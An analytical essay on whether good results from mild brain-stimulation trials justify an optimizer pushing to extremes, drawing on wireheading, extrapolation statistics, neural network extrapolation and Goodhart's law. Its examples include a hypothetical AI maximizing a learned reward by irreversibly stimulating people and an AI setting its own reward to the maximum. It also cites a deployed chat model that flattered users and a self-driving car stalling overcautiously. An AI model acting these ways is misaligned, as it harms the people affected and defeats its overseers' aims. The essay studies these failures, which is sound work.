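# Extrapolating from Mild Induced Pleasure to Optimized Extremes

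## Mild trials of induced pleasure and the extremes nobody has tried

Induced pleasure is pleasure that comes from acting directly on the brain or its chemistry, rather than from events in a person's life. For example, a woman has induced pleasure if she feels a warm glow because of a current from an electrode in her brain, but not if she feels the same glow because her daughter phoned. The mild version covers the intensities and durations that people have tried, and the untested extreme is the same kind of state at an intensity, duration or permanence that nobody has tried.

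If mild trials of induced pleasure keep going well, how much should that reassure anyone about the extremes? A person choosing for herself could increase the intensity gradually and stop when something went wrong. The question is harder when a machine chooses, because a machine that has learned from good mild results may go straight to settings far beyond them.

The best-known name for the extreme is wireheading. AISafety.info's *What is “wireheading”?* traces the word to experiments in which rats could stimulate their own pleasure centers by pressing a button, and some pressed it until they died of hunger or thirst. Writers on AI also use the word for a machine that sets its own reward to the maximum. AI Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* records a looser use that covers cocaine, gambling, and anything else that gives the good feeling without the things people value. Here it means keeping a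 person in strong pleasure by stimulating the brain directly, as with a man who lies in bed for years, perfectly content, while a current runs to his reward center.

### Optimizers, proxies and learned rewards

An optimizer is a system that searches among options for the one that scores highest on some measure. YouTube's recommendation algorithm, for example, looks for the videos that will keep people watching longest. Quanta Magazine quotes a researcher who found that videos about jogging led to videos about running ultramarathons. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, use "optimization power" to mean the capacity to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. They stress that little else comes with this capacity. A powerful optimizer with the goal of making paperclips has no built-in limit on how many to make.

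Viewing time is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants. YouTube can measure how long people watch, but not whether they found the time worthwhile.

A learned reward is a proxy fitted to human choices, ratings or reports. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal in training an update to its GPT-4o model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a system that optimizes too aggressively against a learned reward may find outputs that score highly but that people don't prefer.

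The tested range is the span of settings that have been observed, and extrapolation is predicting the outcome at a setting outside it. If doctors have given a drug at doses between 5 and 20 milligrams, a forecast for 50 milligrams is an extrapolation. Researchers routinely make such forecasts, often in passing. In late 2026 a Chinese team reported that 20 minutes of weak current through the scalp, aimed at a region involved in reward, made healthy volunteers about 10 percent faster at learning how to win money in a simple task, but had no significant effect on learning how to avoid losing it. The team measured learning, not pleasure. Global Times' *Chinese scientists develop non-invasive brain stimulation approach* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Tu Yiheng, as expecting repeated sessions to have "even stronger effects". According to Psychiatric News' *Reward-Targeting Neuromodulation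 Protocol Reduces Depressive Symptoms* (2026), the team also noted that its chosen intensity may not be the best one. Both remarks are sensible, and both concern settings outside the tested range.

### The stimulator

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a brain stimulator with a dial that goes up to 10. Ten thousand volunteers try settings from 0 to 2 for an hour each. They rate the experience well, with higher ratings at higher settings, and nobody is harmed. A machine learns a reward function from these ratings. Its owners then give it control of the dial and tell it to make people feel as good as it can. The reward function gives setting 10 a very high score, although nobody has tried a setting above 2. So the machine could keep people at setting 10 for years, with no way to reverse the effects.

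That choice goes beyond the evidence in three ways. Intensity rises from 2 to 10. Duration goes from an hour to years, and the trial's ten thousand hours can mislead here, because they add up to less than 14 months and no volunteer contributed more than one hour. The third difference is permanence, which is separate from duration. A person could spend ten years at setting 2 and then stop, while a machine could irreversibly rewire someone in an afternoon. Every volunteer's session ended after an hour, as they had all known it would.

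Parts of this already exist in clinics. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) studies algorithms that tune brain stimulation to the individual patient. The algorithm applies a setting, records the response (which can be the patient's own report of symptoms), updates a statistical model, and picks the next setting by weighing the predicted benefit against the model's uncertainty. Where there is no standard measure of success, some clinicians let patients compare one setting with the previous one, a method that *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* likens to "trying on glasses". Dastin-van Rijn and Widge ran their tests on simulated patients, with a safety boundary that the search could not cross, since slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. The big difference in the invented case is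 that the machine has no such boundary at 2.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known earlier version of this story in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines an AI with the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". At first it can only give helpful answers and earn money, and the results improve as it becomes more capable. Then it becomes capable enough to implant electrodes in the sponsor's pleasure centers. A commentary at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes the endpoint of such goals as a permanent "bliss loop". Muehlhauser and Helm describe a similar case, in which a machine restructures human brains so that lying immobile on the ground is maximally pleasant.

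In Bostrom's story, though, the good record came from observing how the AI behaved, and nobody had tested electrodes on the sponsor. The stimulator case is deliberately more favorable to the optimist, because its ten thousand good results come from the electrodes themselves. If good data can ever justify worrying less about the extreme, this kind should.

### The argument that caution dissolves

An optimist about the stimulator could argue like this:

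1. Caution about the state rests only on uncertainty about it.
2. Trials reduce that uncertainty.
3. Mild trials are trials of this state.
4. So enough good mild trials remove the reason for caution about the extreme.

This argument has some merit, because people come to trust a new anesthetic in roughly the same way. But that trust mostly covers doses that doctors have already given.

Premise 1 has respectable support. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his collaborators built a model called the off-switch game, which Quanta Magazine explains with a robot, Robbie, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a human, Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Robbie asks first, Harriet will refuse in the cases where she would lose, and the expected value rises,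 to 18 if every value in the range is equally likely. Russell's group proved that Robbie does better to let Harriet decide unless it is completely certain what she would do, so its caution in this model depends on its uncertainty.

Premise 1 fails only if some reason for caution would remain even with full knowledge. Many people think they have such a reason. The AI Alignment Forum's entry describes a civilization of wireheads, fed and maintained by robots, with no art, love or scientific discovery. Someone who objects to that civilization may grant that setting 10 feels wonderful and still think it a poor way to spend a life. No trial, mild or extreme, would bear on her objection. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, will reply that she has no objection left once she grants that it feels wonderful. Doubt about which of them is right is also uncertainty,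 but ratings of an hour at setting 2 can't reduce it.

Premise 2 would fail if the trials measured the wrong thing. Neuroscientists distinguish wanting, the drive to obtain something, from liking, the enjoyment of having it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that surges of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, correlate poorly with people's ratings of how much they like a drug but do track their ratings of how much they want more of it. So it matters what the company asked its volunteers. The same person can answer "Was that pleasant?" and "Would you like another hour?" differently, and a machine that learned from answers to the second question could end up maximizing craving.

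OpenAI's update shows the same weakness in a real product. The company's prepared tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but a few expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and launched it, found within days that the model was flattering people and validating their doubts and anger, and withdrew it. The company later called the launch "the wrong call". The trial covered ordinary use, so this was hardly a leap to an untested extreme. The tests and user feedback missed the fault, and ten times as many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably wouldn't have caught it any better.

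There is also a gap between "reduce" in premise 2 and "remove" in the conclusion. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much a stock of human comparisons can buy. In their model the true values of the options are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the machine has the results of M comparisons between pairs of options. However cleverly it uses them, the option it picks can beat the average, in expectation, by at most

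σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is a limit on how far the machine's choices may depart from some reference behavior, and p is the share of options that are relevant to a given request. If p is 1 and K is large, ten thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most about 4.5σ and a million allow at most about 5.4σ, so a hundred times the data raises the ceiling by a fifth. The theory held up well in experiments where a large language model's judgments stood in for the true preferences and smaller models learned from them.

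This is a limit on benefit and doesn't directly measure danger. But the model's assumption that values are independent bears directly on the optimist's argument. Under that assumption, comparisons among tried options give no information about untried ones, whose expected value stays at the average however large M gets. Premise 3 is therefore false in the model by construction. On a dial, results at setting 2 are surely some guide to setting 2.1, but how much further up they remain a guide is in dispute.

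Premise 3 is therefore true if setting 10 is more of what the volunteers had, and false otherwise. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses the problem of carrying a concept into situations unlike those it came from. One example is mass, a concept people formed in everyday conditions and had to rework for special relativity. "The state the volunteers rated well" may need similar rework at setting 10. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a learned reward may extrapolate incorrectly where human labels are scarce, and there are no labels between settings 2 and 10. When a proxy fails because optimization has pushed it to such extremes, the failure is called extremal Goodhart.

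The premise can also hold for intensity but fail over time. An optimist might be right that an hour at setting 3 is much like an hour at setting 2, but wrong that the thousandth hour is like the first. Drugs give some reason to take that possibility seriously. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, wanting grows as an addiction develops but liking does not, so a person's life can become very different even if the dose stays the same.

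The argument depends on what "state" means. In premise 1 it has to mean the extreme, since that is what people are being cautious about. In premise 3 it has to be broad enough to cover an hour at setting 1. If it means "induced pleasure" throughout, premise 3 is trivially true, but the trials may have mostly reduced uncertainty about the mild end. If it means "setting 10, for years, with no way back", nobody has run a trial of it. The optimist needs evidence that the volunteers' experience is like the state the machine would choose in the respects that matter.

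### The cost of caution that never ends

Optimists have a serious objection to this caution. If no amount of good data could ever justify relaxing it, then by the same reasoning we would have to reject every new good, because every new good was once outside the range anyone had tested. The first patient to have surgery under ether, for example, had no long record to consult.

Such caution would permanently rule out the future that the philosopher David Pearce hopes for. In an abstract on HedWeb, he proposes using genome reform and AI to replace the biology of pain with "information-sensitive gradients of bliss", states of well-being that vary with circumstances, so that people can still function, but never drop below neutral. Nobody has lived like that, so if we required evidence from inside such a life before allowing anyone to begin one, nobody ever could. The delay would also harm people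 who are suffering now. *Wireheading Done Right* complains that the idea of wireheading tends to end conversations and that few people seriously try to build the best case for it. That seems a fair complaint about at least some of the debate.

Machines can have this fault too. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher on human-robot interaction, told Quanta Magazine that she has often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stopped to avoid something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

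Anyone who defends a rule of caution, meaning a decision rule that makes a system avoid or delay options it is uncertain about, should be able to say what evidence would lift the rule. This is easy for intensity, where a trial at 2.5 could be followed, if it goes well, by one at 3. Evidence about duration takes longer to gather, but a volunteer could stay in the state for a week and then for a month. For an irreversible state, it is hard to say what the next small step would be.

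## What data from a tested range can show about values outside it

Premise 3 of the optimist's argument was that mild trials are trials of the extreme. In statistical terms, this means that ratings from settings 0 to 2 are good evidence about setting 10. Claims like this are sometimes true, and astronomers and engineers rely on them. But the ratings can support a conclusion about setting 10 only with an added assumption about how the benefit changes between 2 and 10.

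Interpolation, the opposite of extrapolation, means predicting the outcome at a setting between tested ones, such as 1.3 on the stimulator's dial. The two are easy to tell apart on a single dial, but people often confuse them when there are several variables.

### Checking whether a question lies outside the data

In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), the political scientists King and Zeng offered a test for whether a question requires extrapolation. The test uses the convex hull of the data, which is the smallest region that contains every observation and every straight line between them. With two variables, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the plotted points. Questions about points inside the hull call for interpolation, and questions about points outside it call for extrapolation. The definition works for any number of variables, but computing the hull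 was impractical beyond eight or nine. King and Zeng found a way to check whether a point is inside the hull without computing it.

King and Zeng applied the convex hull test to a popular question in their field, what would happen if autocracies became democracies and vice versa. Their data covered 5,814 country-years (one country in one year), with measures such as trade openness, infant mortality and population density. A democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996 fell outside the hull, and so did an autocratic Canada, because no autocracy in the data was otherwise much like Canada. Changing the type of government required extrapolation for 71.6 percent of the country-years. King and Zeng concluded that many published analyses could be "theoretical exercises masquerading as empirical estimation".

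Setting 10 on the stimulator fails the test by a wide margin, since it is 8 units from the nearest tested setting, four times the width of the tested range. Every session lasted one hour, so the sessions of all ten thousand volunteers fall on a single line on a graph of intensity against duration. Setting 1 for two hours is therefore also outside the hull, even though setting 1 is in the middle of the tested intensities.

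Being outside the hull matters because of what King and Zeng call model dependence, the amount by which two models that fit the data about equally well disagree about some other point. They proved a ceiling on it. If the two models agree at the center of the data, and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂, then at a distance d from that center they can disagree by at most

(L₁ + L₂) · d.

The room for disagreement between models grows in proportion to the distance from the tested range. Ordinary confidence intervals don't show this, because calculating them requires assuming that the chosen model is right. They widen farther from the data, but only as much as that model implies.

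Failing the hull test is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a prediction is wrong. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes that when there are many variables, most new cases fall outside the hull of the old ones, and many predictions about them are still accurate. A researcher who knows the right formula also doesn't need the test. In their later reply to critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng prefer tests based on the data when, as is usual, the researcher is not certain of the formula or of whether it still applies in the new case.

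### A straight line through the ratings

Suppose each volunteer's rating equals the true benefit at his or her setting plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that the settings are spread evenly from 0 to 2. The simplest way to predict setting 10 is to fit a straight line and extend it. Massey University's *Lecture 8 Prediction in Simple Linear Regression* gives the standard error of the line's height at a setting x₀:

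σ √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / S).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of volunteers, x̄ is their average setting, and S is the sum of the squared distances of their settings from that average. In the trial x̄ is 1 and S is about n/3, so at setting 10 the formula gives √(244/n), which is about 1.56 with 100 volunteers and 0.16 with 10,000. The optimist's case at its best is therefore mathematically correct. If the benefit really does follow a straight line, data from 10,000 people who never went above 2 can give a quite precise estimate of the benefit at setting 10.

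Now suppose the true benefit at setting x is x − 0.02x³. It rises until about setting 4, falls back to zero near 7, and is −10 at setting 10. Between 0 and 2 the curve is nearly straight. The best-fitting line there is about 0.03 + 0.93x, which stays within 0.05 of the curve, a twentieth of the noise in a single rating. The line predicts 9.3 at setting 10. With 10,000 volunteers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9.0 to 9.6, and the true value of −10 is more than 100 standard errors from the prediction. Adding volunteers would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 9.3.

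The company could check for the curve in the usual way, by adding a cubic term to the line and seeing whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. At the conventional 5 percent significance level, this test would detect the curve only about 44 percent of the time with 10,000 volunteers, but almost always with 100,000.

A cleverer test could not do much better. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, proved a limit that applies to every possible test. Take two candidate processes whose typical (root-mean-square) gap within the tested range is ε. Whatever procedure someone uses to choose between them, its chance of being right, in whichever of the two cases is worse for it, is at most

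Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero. Between the line and the curve ε is about 0.018, so with 10,000 volunteers the limit is about 82 percent, and guessing would already give 50. The limit also covers the common practice of holding back some of the volunteers to check the model, since the people held back had settings between 0 and 2 as well.

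Noticing the curve is also much easier than predicting its values outside the tested range. The table shows what the company would predict for setting 10, where the true value is −10, if it fitted a line, a quadratic or a cubic to the ratings.

| Shape fitted | Average prediction at setting 10 | Standard error, 10,000 volunteers | Standard error, 100,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 9.3 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
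| Quadratic | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Cubic | −10 | 48 | 15 |

A company that saw the bend and fitted a quadratic would still recommend setting 10. A company that fitted the correct shape would be right on average, but with 100,000 volunteers its 95 percent interval would run from about −40 to +20. It would need around ten million volunteers to reach the precision that the straight line appears to have with a hundred. So more mild data do help here, very slowly, and only for someone who has already picked the right shape. (This is a case of model insufficiency, in which the fitted pattern was too simple and its error grows outside the tested range.)

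In a worse case, benefit rises by 1 per setting up to setting 3 and then falls by 5 per setting. This is an example of regime change, where a different process takes over beyond some point. At setting 10 the benefit is −32, while the line predicts +10. The difference of 42 is within King and Zeng's ceiling, which is 54 for slopes of 1 and 5 at a distance of 9. Below setting 2 the line is exactly right, so the gap ε is zero and Aguilar and colleagues' limit stays at one half however many volunteers take part. Even a million sessions in that range would predict the break no better than chance.

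Data from just outside the old range would be much more useful than further data from inside it. Testing a hundred volunteers at settings between 2 and 3 would distinguish the line from the cubic curve about as well as testing ten thousand below 2. Aguilar and colleagues saw the same advantage in simulations of choosing the right family of formulas for a sine wave. Checking against data just past the boundary identified the right family in all 300 trials, while cross-validation, which reuses the data inside the range, did so in 81 percent. But data from volunteers between 2 and 3 would still give no evidence of a break at 3.

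### A model that stays unsure

A straight line is a strong assumption, and statisticians have more flexible tools. A Gaussian process starts from no particular formula. It treats the benefits at different settings as correlated random quantities, and a function called the kernel specifies how strongly the benefits at any two settings go together. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, give the variance that remains at a setting x after n observations:

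V(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (Kₙ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

The first term is the variance before any data. The second is the amount the data subtract from it. This amount depends on kₙ(x), the list of kernel values between x and each tested setting, and on Kₙ, the table of kernel values among the tested settings (I is the identity matrix). The formula doesn't include the ratings, so with a given kernel, wonderful results at settings 0 to 2 reduce the uncertainty about setting 10 exactly as much as dull or terrible ones would.

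With an exponential kernel of length scale 2, the correlation between the benefits at two settings is e^(−r/2), where r is the distance between them. For settings 2 and 10, the correlation is 0.018. Even if the company learned the benefit perfectly at every setting from 0 to 2, the variance at setting 10 would still be 1 − e^(−8) of its starting value, or 99.97 percent. The same data would reduce the standard deviation to 31 percent of its starting level at setting 2.1, 63 percent at 2.5 and 80 percent at 3. It seems sensible that the volunteers' ratings would give real reassurance about slightly stronger settings and practically none about 10.

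An optimist can fairly object that the exponential kernel was chosen to give this answer. It implies that benefit changes jaggedly with the setting, while most responses to a dose are smoother. A length scale of 100 would also reduce the remaining variance at setting 10 to 15 percent. But smoothness is risky to assume by default. At the original length scale, the Gaussian kernel, perhaps the most popular kernel, makes the correlation e^(−r²/8). Settings 2 and 10 then have a correlation of only 0.0003, even weaker than under the exponential kernel. Yet Karvonen and Oates's bound implies that 150 noise-free measurements anywhere between 0 and 2 would push the variance at setting 10 below a ten-millionth of its starting value. With noisy ratings, the variance still falls to zero eventually.

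This happens because functions drawn from the Gaussian kernel are so smooth that a short stretch of one determines the rest. Karvonen and Oates write that for such a model "local information is therefore global information". They think people rarely believe this about whatever they are modeling, but note that popular software uses the Gaussian kernel by default, and they recommend rougher kernels. One of these, the Matérn kernel of order 3/2, produces functions with a well-defined slope everywhere, so the complaint about jaggedness doesn't apply to it. With a length scale of 2, perfect knowledge of the function at every setting up to 2 would still leave 99.99 percent of the variance at setting 10.

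Vazquez and Bect (2009) proved in *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions* that with exponential and Matérn kernels, uncertainty at a point goes to zero only if observations come arbitrarily close to it, whereas with the Gaussian kernel it can go to zero without any observations nearby.

All these models use the same volunteers and ratings. A model that assumes a straight line or a Gaussian kernel can become confident about setting 10, while one that assumes an exponential kernel with a short length scale can't. The difference comes from the assumed shape, and the number of volunteers affects only how fast confidence grows. So an optimist who cites ten thousand good sessions as evidence about setting 10 still has to justify a shape, and sessions below setting 2 provide little evidence for one.

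### How neural networks extrapolate

A learned reward is usually a neural network, and people choose the shape of the function it fits less openly than they would choose a line or a kernel. The network still outputs a number at setting 10, and its design and training determine that number.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary feedforward networks on various curves and examined their predictions outside the training range. The networks were built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Almost immediately outside the range, the predictions became straight lines along any direction leading away from the origin, and a linear fit explained more than 99 percent of their variation in every case. The networks therefore failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots, but succeeded when the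 true function was linear. Xu and colleagues also proved that predictions become linear in this way for a simplified kind of network, extremely wide and with two layers.

Even on linear targets, the networks extrapolated well only when the training data covered every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input fixed throughout training, the networks extrapolated badly. The stimulator trial has the same defect, because duration was one hour for everyone. A network trained on its ratings would probably continue the rise in a straight line and score setting 10 at around 8 or 9. Its score for a thousand hours would be close to arbitrary.

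Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested neural networks on high-dimensional inputs, such as photographs and product reviews, that were less and less like the training data. Across eight datasets, the predictions tended to drift toward a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Kang and colleagues attribute this drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals inside the network, which lets the constants built into its layers dominate the output.

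A learned reward that took brain scans as input might well behave like this. Setting 10 would score about 1, the average rating in the trial, and a machine maximizing the score would stay near setting 2. Kang and colleagues suggest exploiting this tendency by training networks so that the constant they fall back on is a cautious choice, such as declining to answer. This worked surprisingly well in their tests. They say they can't yet specify when the drift will occur, and their exceptions include adversarial inputs, which are deliberately constructed to fool the network. That exception is worrying for a learned reward because an optimizer also searches for inputs with unusual scores.

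Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that each finding is right in its own setting. A network with few inputs and no cap on its output tends to extrapolate in a straight line. Many inputs, or layers that keep the internal signals within bounds, favor the drift to a constant. To test the effect of unit type, Rocha and colleagues trained three networks on the curve x² between −3 and 3, and all three fitted it almost perfectly. Beyond 3, the ReLU network continued at roughly the curve's slope at that point. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have an upper limit, leveled off at a little over 20. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, also ended up following straight lines, and at x = 200 it predicted about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

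Rocha and colleagues also found that increasing the training points from 5 to 150 cut a network's error inside the range to about an eighth, because the network put its bends in better places. The extra data did not change the kind of curve it could draw outside the range. The researchers argue that a network can extrapolate correctly only if it can represent the true process exactly and the data reveal every bend in that process. A ReLU network can exactly represent the benefit that breaks at setting 3, but it will still get setting 10 wrong because no volunteer was tested above setting 2, so the data don't reveal the break.

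Networks with other designs extrapolate in other shapes. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey, points out that networks which multiply their inputs together can continue a polynomial, whereas a ReLU network extrapolates in a straight line. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (Nzoyem, 2026) presents a method that tries to learn the shape from the data. It divides the training data into concentric shells, learns how the fitted network changes from one shell to the next, and continues that sequence outward. The method matched or beat the best existing ones on a cosine curve and on air-quality sensor readings. But it still has to assume that the pattern linking the inner shells continues, which is false for a benefit that breaks at 3.

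### What licenses extrapolation

Scientists extrapolate successfully when they have some reason, beyond a good fit to the data, to trust that the curve keeps its shape outside the tested range.

The best reason to trust a prediction outside the tested range is a known mechanism. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues used data from 1,881 planets orbiting within half the Earth's distance from the Sun to predict the orbital periods of 481 planets farther out. A model with the form of Kepler's law was off by about 4 percent, and a related method that searches for simple equations was off by about 2 percent. A neural network given the raw distances and masses was off by 79 percent, although it had been off by only 7 percent on the closer planets. All of them used the same data from the closer planets, which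 were enough for the models built on the law because it left only a few numbers to estimate.

Building partial knowledge of a mechanism into a model can make it extrapolate worse than building in none. In an artificial problem with four interacting periodic variables, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network the correct structure for only some of the variables, and it extrapolated worse than a network given none. In another test, they gave a network a wave frequency that was wrong by 10 percent. It fitted the training range slightly better than a network with the right frequency, but its error outside that range was about thirty times larger. No law connecting electrode current to felt pleasure is nearly as well established as Kepler's laws. Partial theories of the brain's reward system may therefore be a poor basis for extrapolating to setting 10, even if they fit the volunteers' ratings well.

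A justified constraint on a function's shape can also support predictions outside the tested range, even without a full mechanism. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) study holomorphic functions, which roughly means functions that a power series describes exactly around every point, even when the inputs are complex numbers. They prove that for suitable functions of this kind, error keeps shrinking as data accumulate even well outside the training range, and they work out how far outside this holds. They also report experiments in which one network learned a function for the weight of an aircraft wing and another learned to solve the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In both, the error on inputs far from the training data kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than the error on familiar inputs.

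The constraint is justified here because mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many families of differential equations depend on their parameters in this very smooth way. No such proof exists for pleasure. Smoothness also helps less the farther a value lies from the tested range. If we apply Adcock and colleagues' condition to the dial and require the error to fall roughly in proportion to the amount of data, the smoothness requirement is about two thousand times stricter at setting 10 than at 2.1. The cubic benefit is a polynomial, so it is smooth enough to meet any such requirement, whereas the benefit that breaks at 3 is not holomorphic.

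People can also extrapolate when a related system has already reached the extreme. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell into a red giant partly because they can see older stars of similar mass that have done so. King and Zeng's data include a similar case. In 1989, just before Hungary became a democracy, someone could have asked what would happen if it did. Hungary's own record as an autocracy was little help, but the question fell inside the hull because the data included democracies that resembled Hungary in other respects. About a quarter of the country-years were close to the imagined democratic Hungary, and almost none were close to the imagined democratic Saudi Arabia. This shows that relevant evidence existed, but not that a forecast based on it would have been correct.

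Data from a related system tested over a wider range in effect turn an extrapolation into an interpolation, provided the two systems are alike in whatever governs the outcome. For the stimulator, the related systems could be animals, or patients who have had stronger or longer stimulation than any volunteer. A rat that has lived with a strong current for weeks provides evidence about duration that ten thousand one-hour sessions can't. How well that evidence applies to people depends on whether rats and people adapt to the current in the same way, and on whether what the experimenters recorded in the rat was pleasure.

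## Extremal Goodhart: why a sound pattern can fail at the extremes

Goodhart's law is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and people now usually quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is relevant here because the stimulator's learned reward is a measure used as a target.

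### Four ways a proxy can fail

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant separates four ways in which optimizing a proxy can go wrong, with examples from basketball:

- **Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. Height does help in basketball, but anyone who picks players by height alone also picks for whatever makes height differ from ability. The best player is only 6′3″, Garrabrant notes, and a random seven-footer in his twenties probably wouldn't be as good.
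- **Causal Goodhart** happens when two things go together but raising one doesn't raise the other. Someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall, and start practicing basketball.
- **Adversarial Goodhart** happens when other people have a reason to game the proxy. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.
- **Extremal Goodhart** happens when situations with an extreme proxy value differ from the ordinary ones where people observed the pattern. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 8′11″ because of a disorder of his pituitary gland. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet, so he would have struggled to play at all.

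All four could affect the stimulator. Noise in the ratings might make a mediocre setting look like the best one. A machine that could influence what people report might raise the ratings without making anyone feel better, and a manufacturer who profits from high ratings might coach the volunteers. Extremal failure can occur without any of these problems. Setting 10 could be terrible even if the ratings were honest and nearly free of noise, and the current really caused the pleasure.

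If noise is the only problem, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, although it will probably be worse than its score suggests. With extremal Goodhart, an option with a fairly high score can be a better choice. Garrabrant therefore suggests remedies that stop short of the maximum, such as quantilization, which picks at random among options that score well.

### Selecting too hard

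Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example in which a correlation is sound but heavy selection still makes it useless. Each option has a proxy value and a goal value. The two values are positively correlated, and each follows a bell curve centered on zero. No option lies farther than some distance r from the center. On a graph with the proxy on the horizontal axis and the goal on the vertical axis, the options fill a disc and are densest along a rising diagonal.

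Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and r is 3. Someone draws n options at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. The average goal value is 0 for a single draw, about 1.1 for the best of 10 and about 1.4 for the best of 100. After that it falls, to about 1 for the best of 10,000, 0.5 for the best of a million and 0.1 for the best of a hundred million. With unlimited draws, the winner is the rightmost point of the disc, where the proxy is 3 and the goal is exactly 0.

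Light selection moves up the diagonal, where the goal rises by 0.8 for each 1-point rise in the proxy. The diagonal meets the boundary at a proxy value of about 2.3. Selection can push the proxy much higher only by moving down along the boundary, where the goal can be at most √(9 − proxy²). At a proxy value of 2.9, the goal is less than 0.8.

Even a person who knew that the correlation was exactly 0.8 would make this mistake unless she also knew where the options run out. She would rarely learn that from random samples, since only about one option in a million has a proxy value above 2.9.

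In this example, heavy selection leads to an average goal value rather than a disastrous one because of where the boundary lies. If the disc were centered one unit lower on the goal axis, its rightmost point would have a goal value of −1.

### Model insufficiency and regime change

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide extremal Goodhart into the two forms that the cubic and broken benefit curves illustrated earlier. They write M for the proxy, G for the goal and s for the state of the world. For model insufficiency their formula is

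M = G(s) + G′(s),

where G′ is the error that comes from simplifying (it isn't a derivative here). This error is small in the region where someone fitted the proxy, and selecting for high M moves toward states where it is large. Their example is a machine learning system that uses a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. If the stimulator's proxy is simply the setting x, and the true benefit is x − 0.02x³, then G′ is 0.02x³. That comes to 0.16 at setting 2 and 20 at setting 10.

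Their formula for regime change is

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

Here x and y are two different gaps between proxy and goal, and a is the point where one replaces the other. The paper's example is wind speed, which varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. A person could have the lower pattern exactly right and still be wrong higher up. In brain stimulation, a seizure is a plausible example of such a change.

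More data from the mild range can reveal model insufficiency but not regime change. In model insufficiency, the same process operates inside and outside the tested range, so the error is also present in the mild results, and enough volunteers will eventually reveal it, as they would with the cubic curve. In regime change, more data from below a make the estimate of x more precise but give no information about y, and they show only that a lies above the tested range. For the benefit that breaks at setting 3, x is zero, and y is a loss of 6 for every setting above 3.

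### Errors with heavy tails

How much optimization is too much? Several theorems tie the answer to how often the proxy makes very large errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy U as the true value V plus an error X. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0.

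Suppose an option has a proxy score of 10. Either the option is very good, or it is ordinary and the proxy greatly overestimates it. If true values follow a standard normal distribution, the probability of a value above 10 is less than 10⁻²³. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, the probability of an error above 10 is one in a thousand. The high score is therefore almost certainly due to error. If the errors were also normal, with the same spread as the values, the score would most likely be half value and half error, and the option's expected value would be 5.

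Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of both results. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives options no better on average than random ones. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit. Both proofs assume that the error is independent of the value, which the researchers say seems false in practice.

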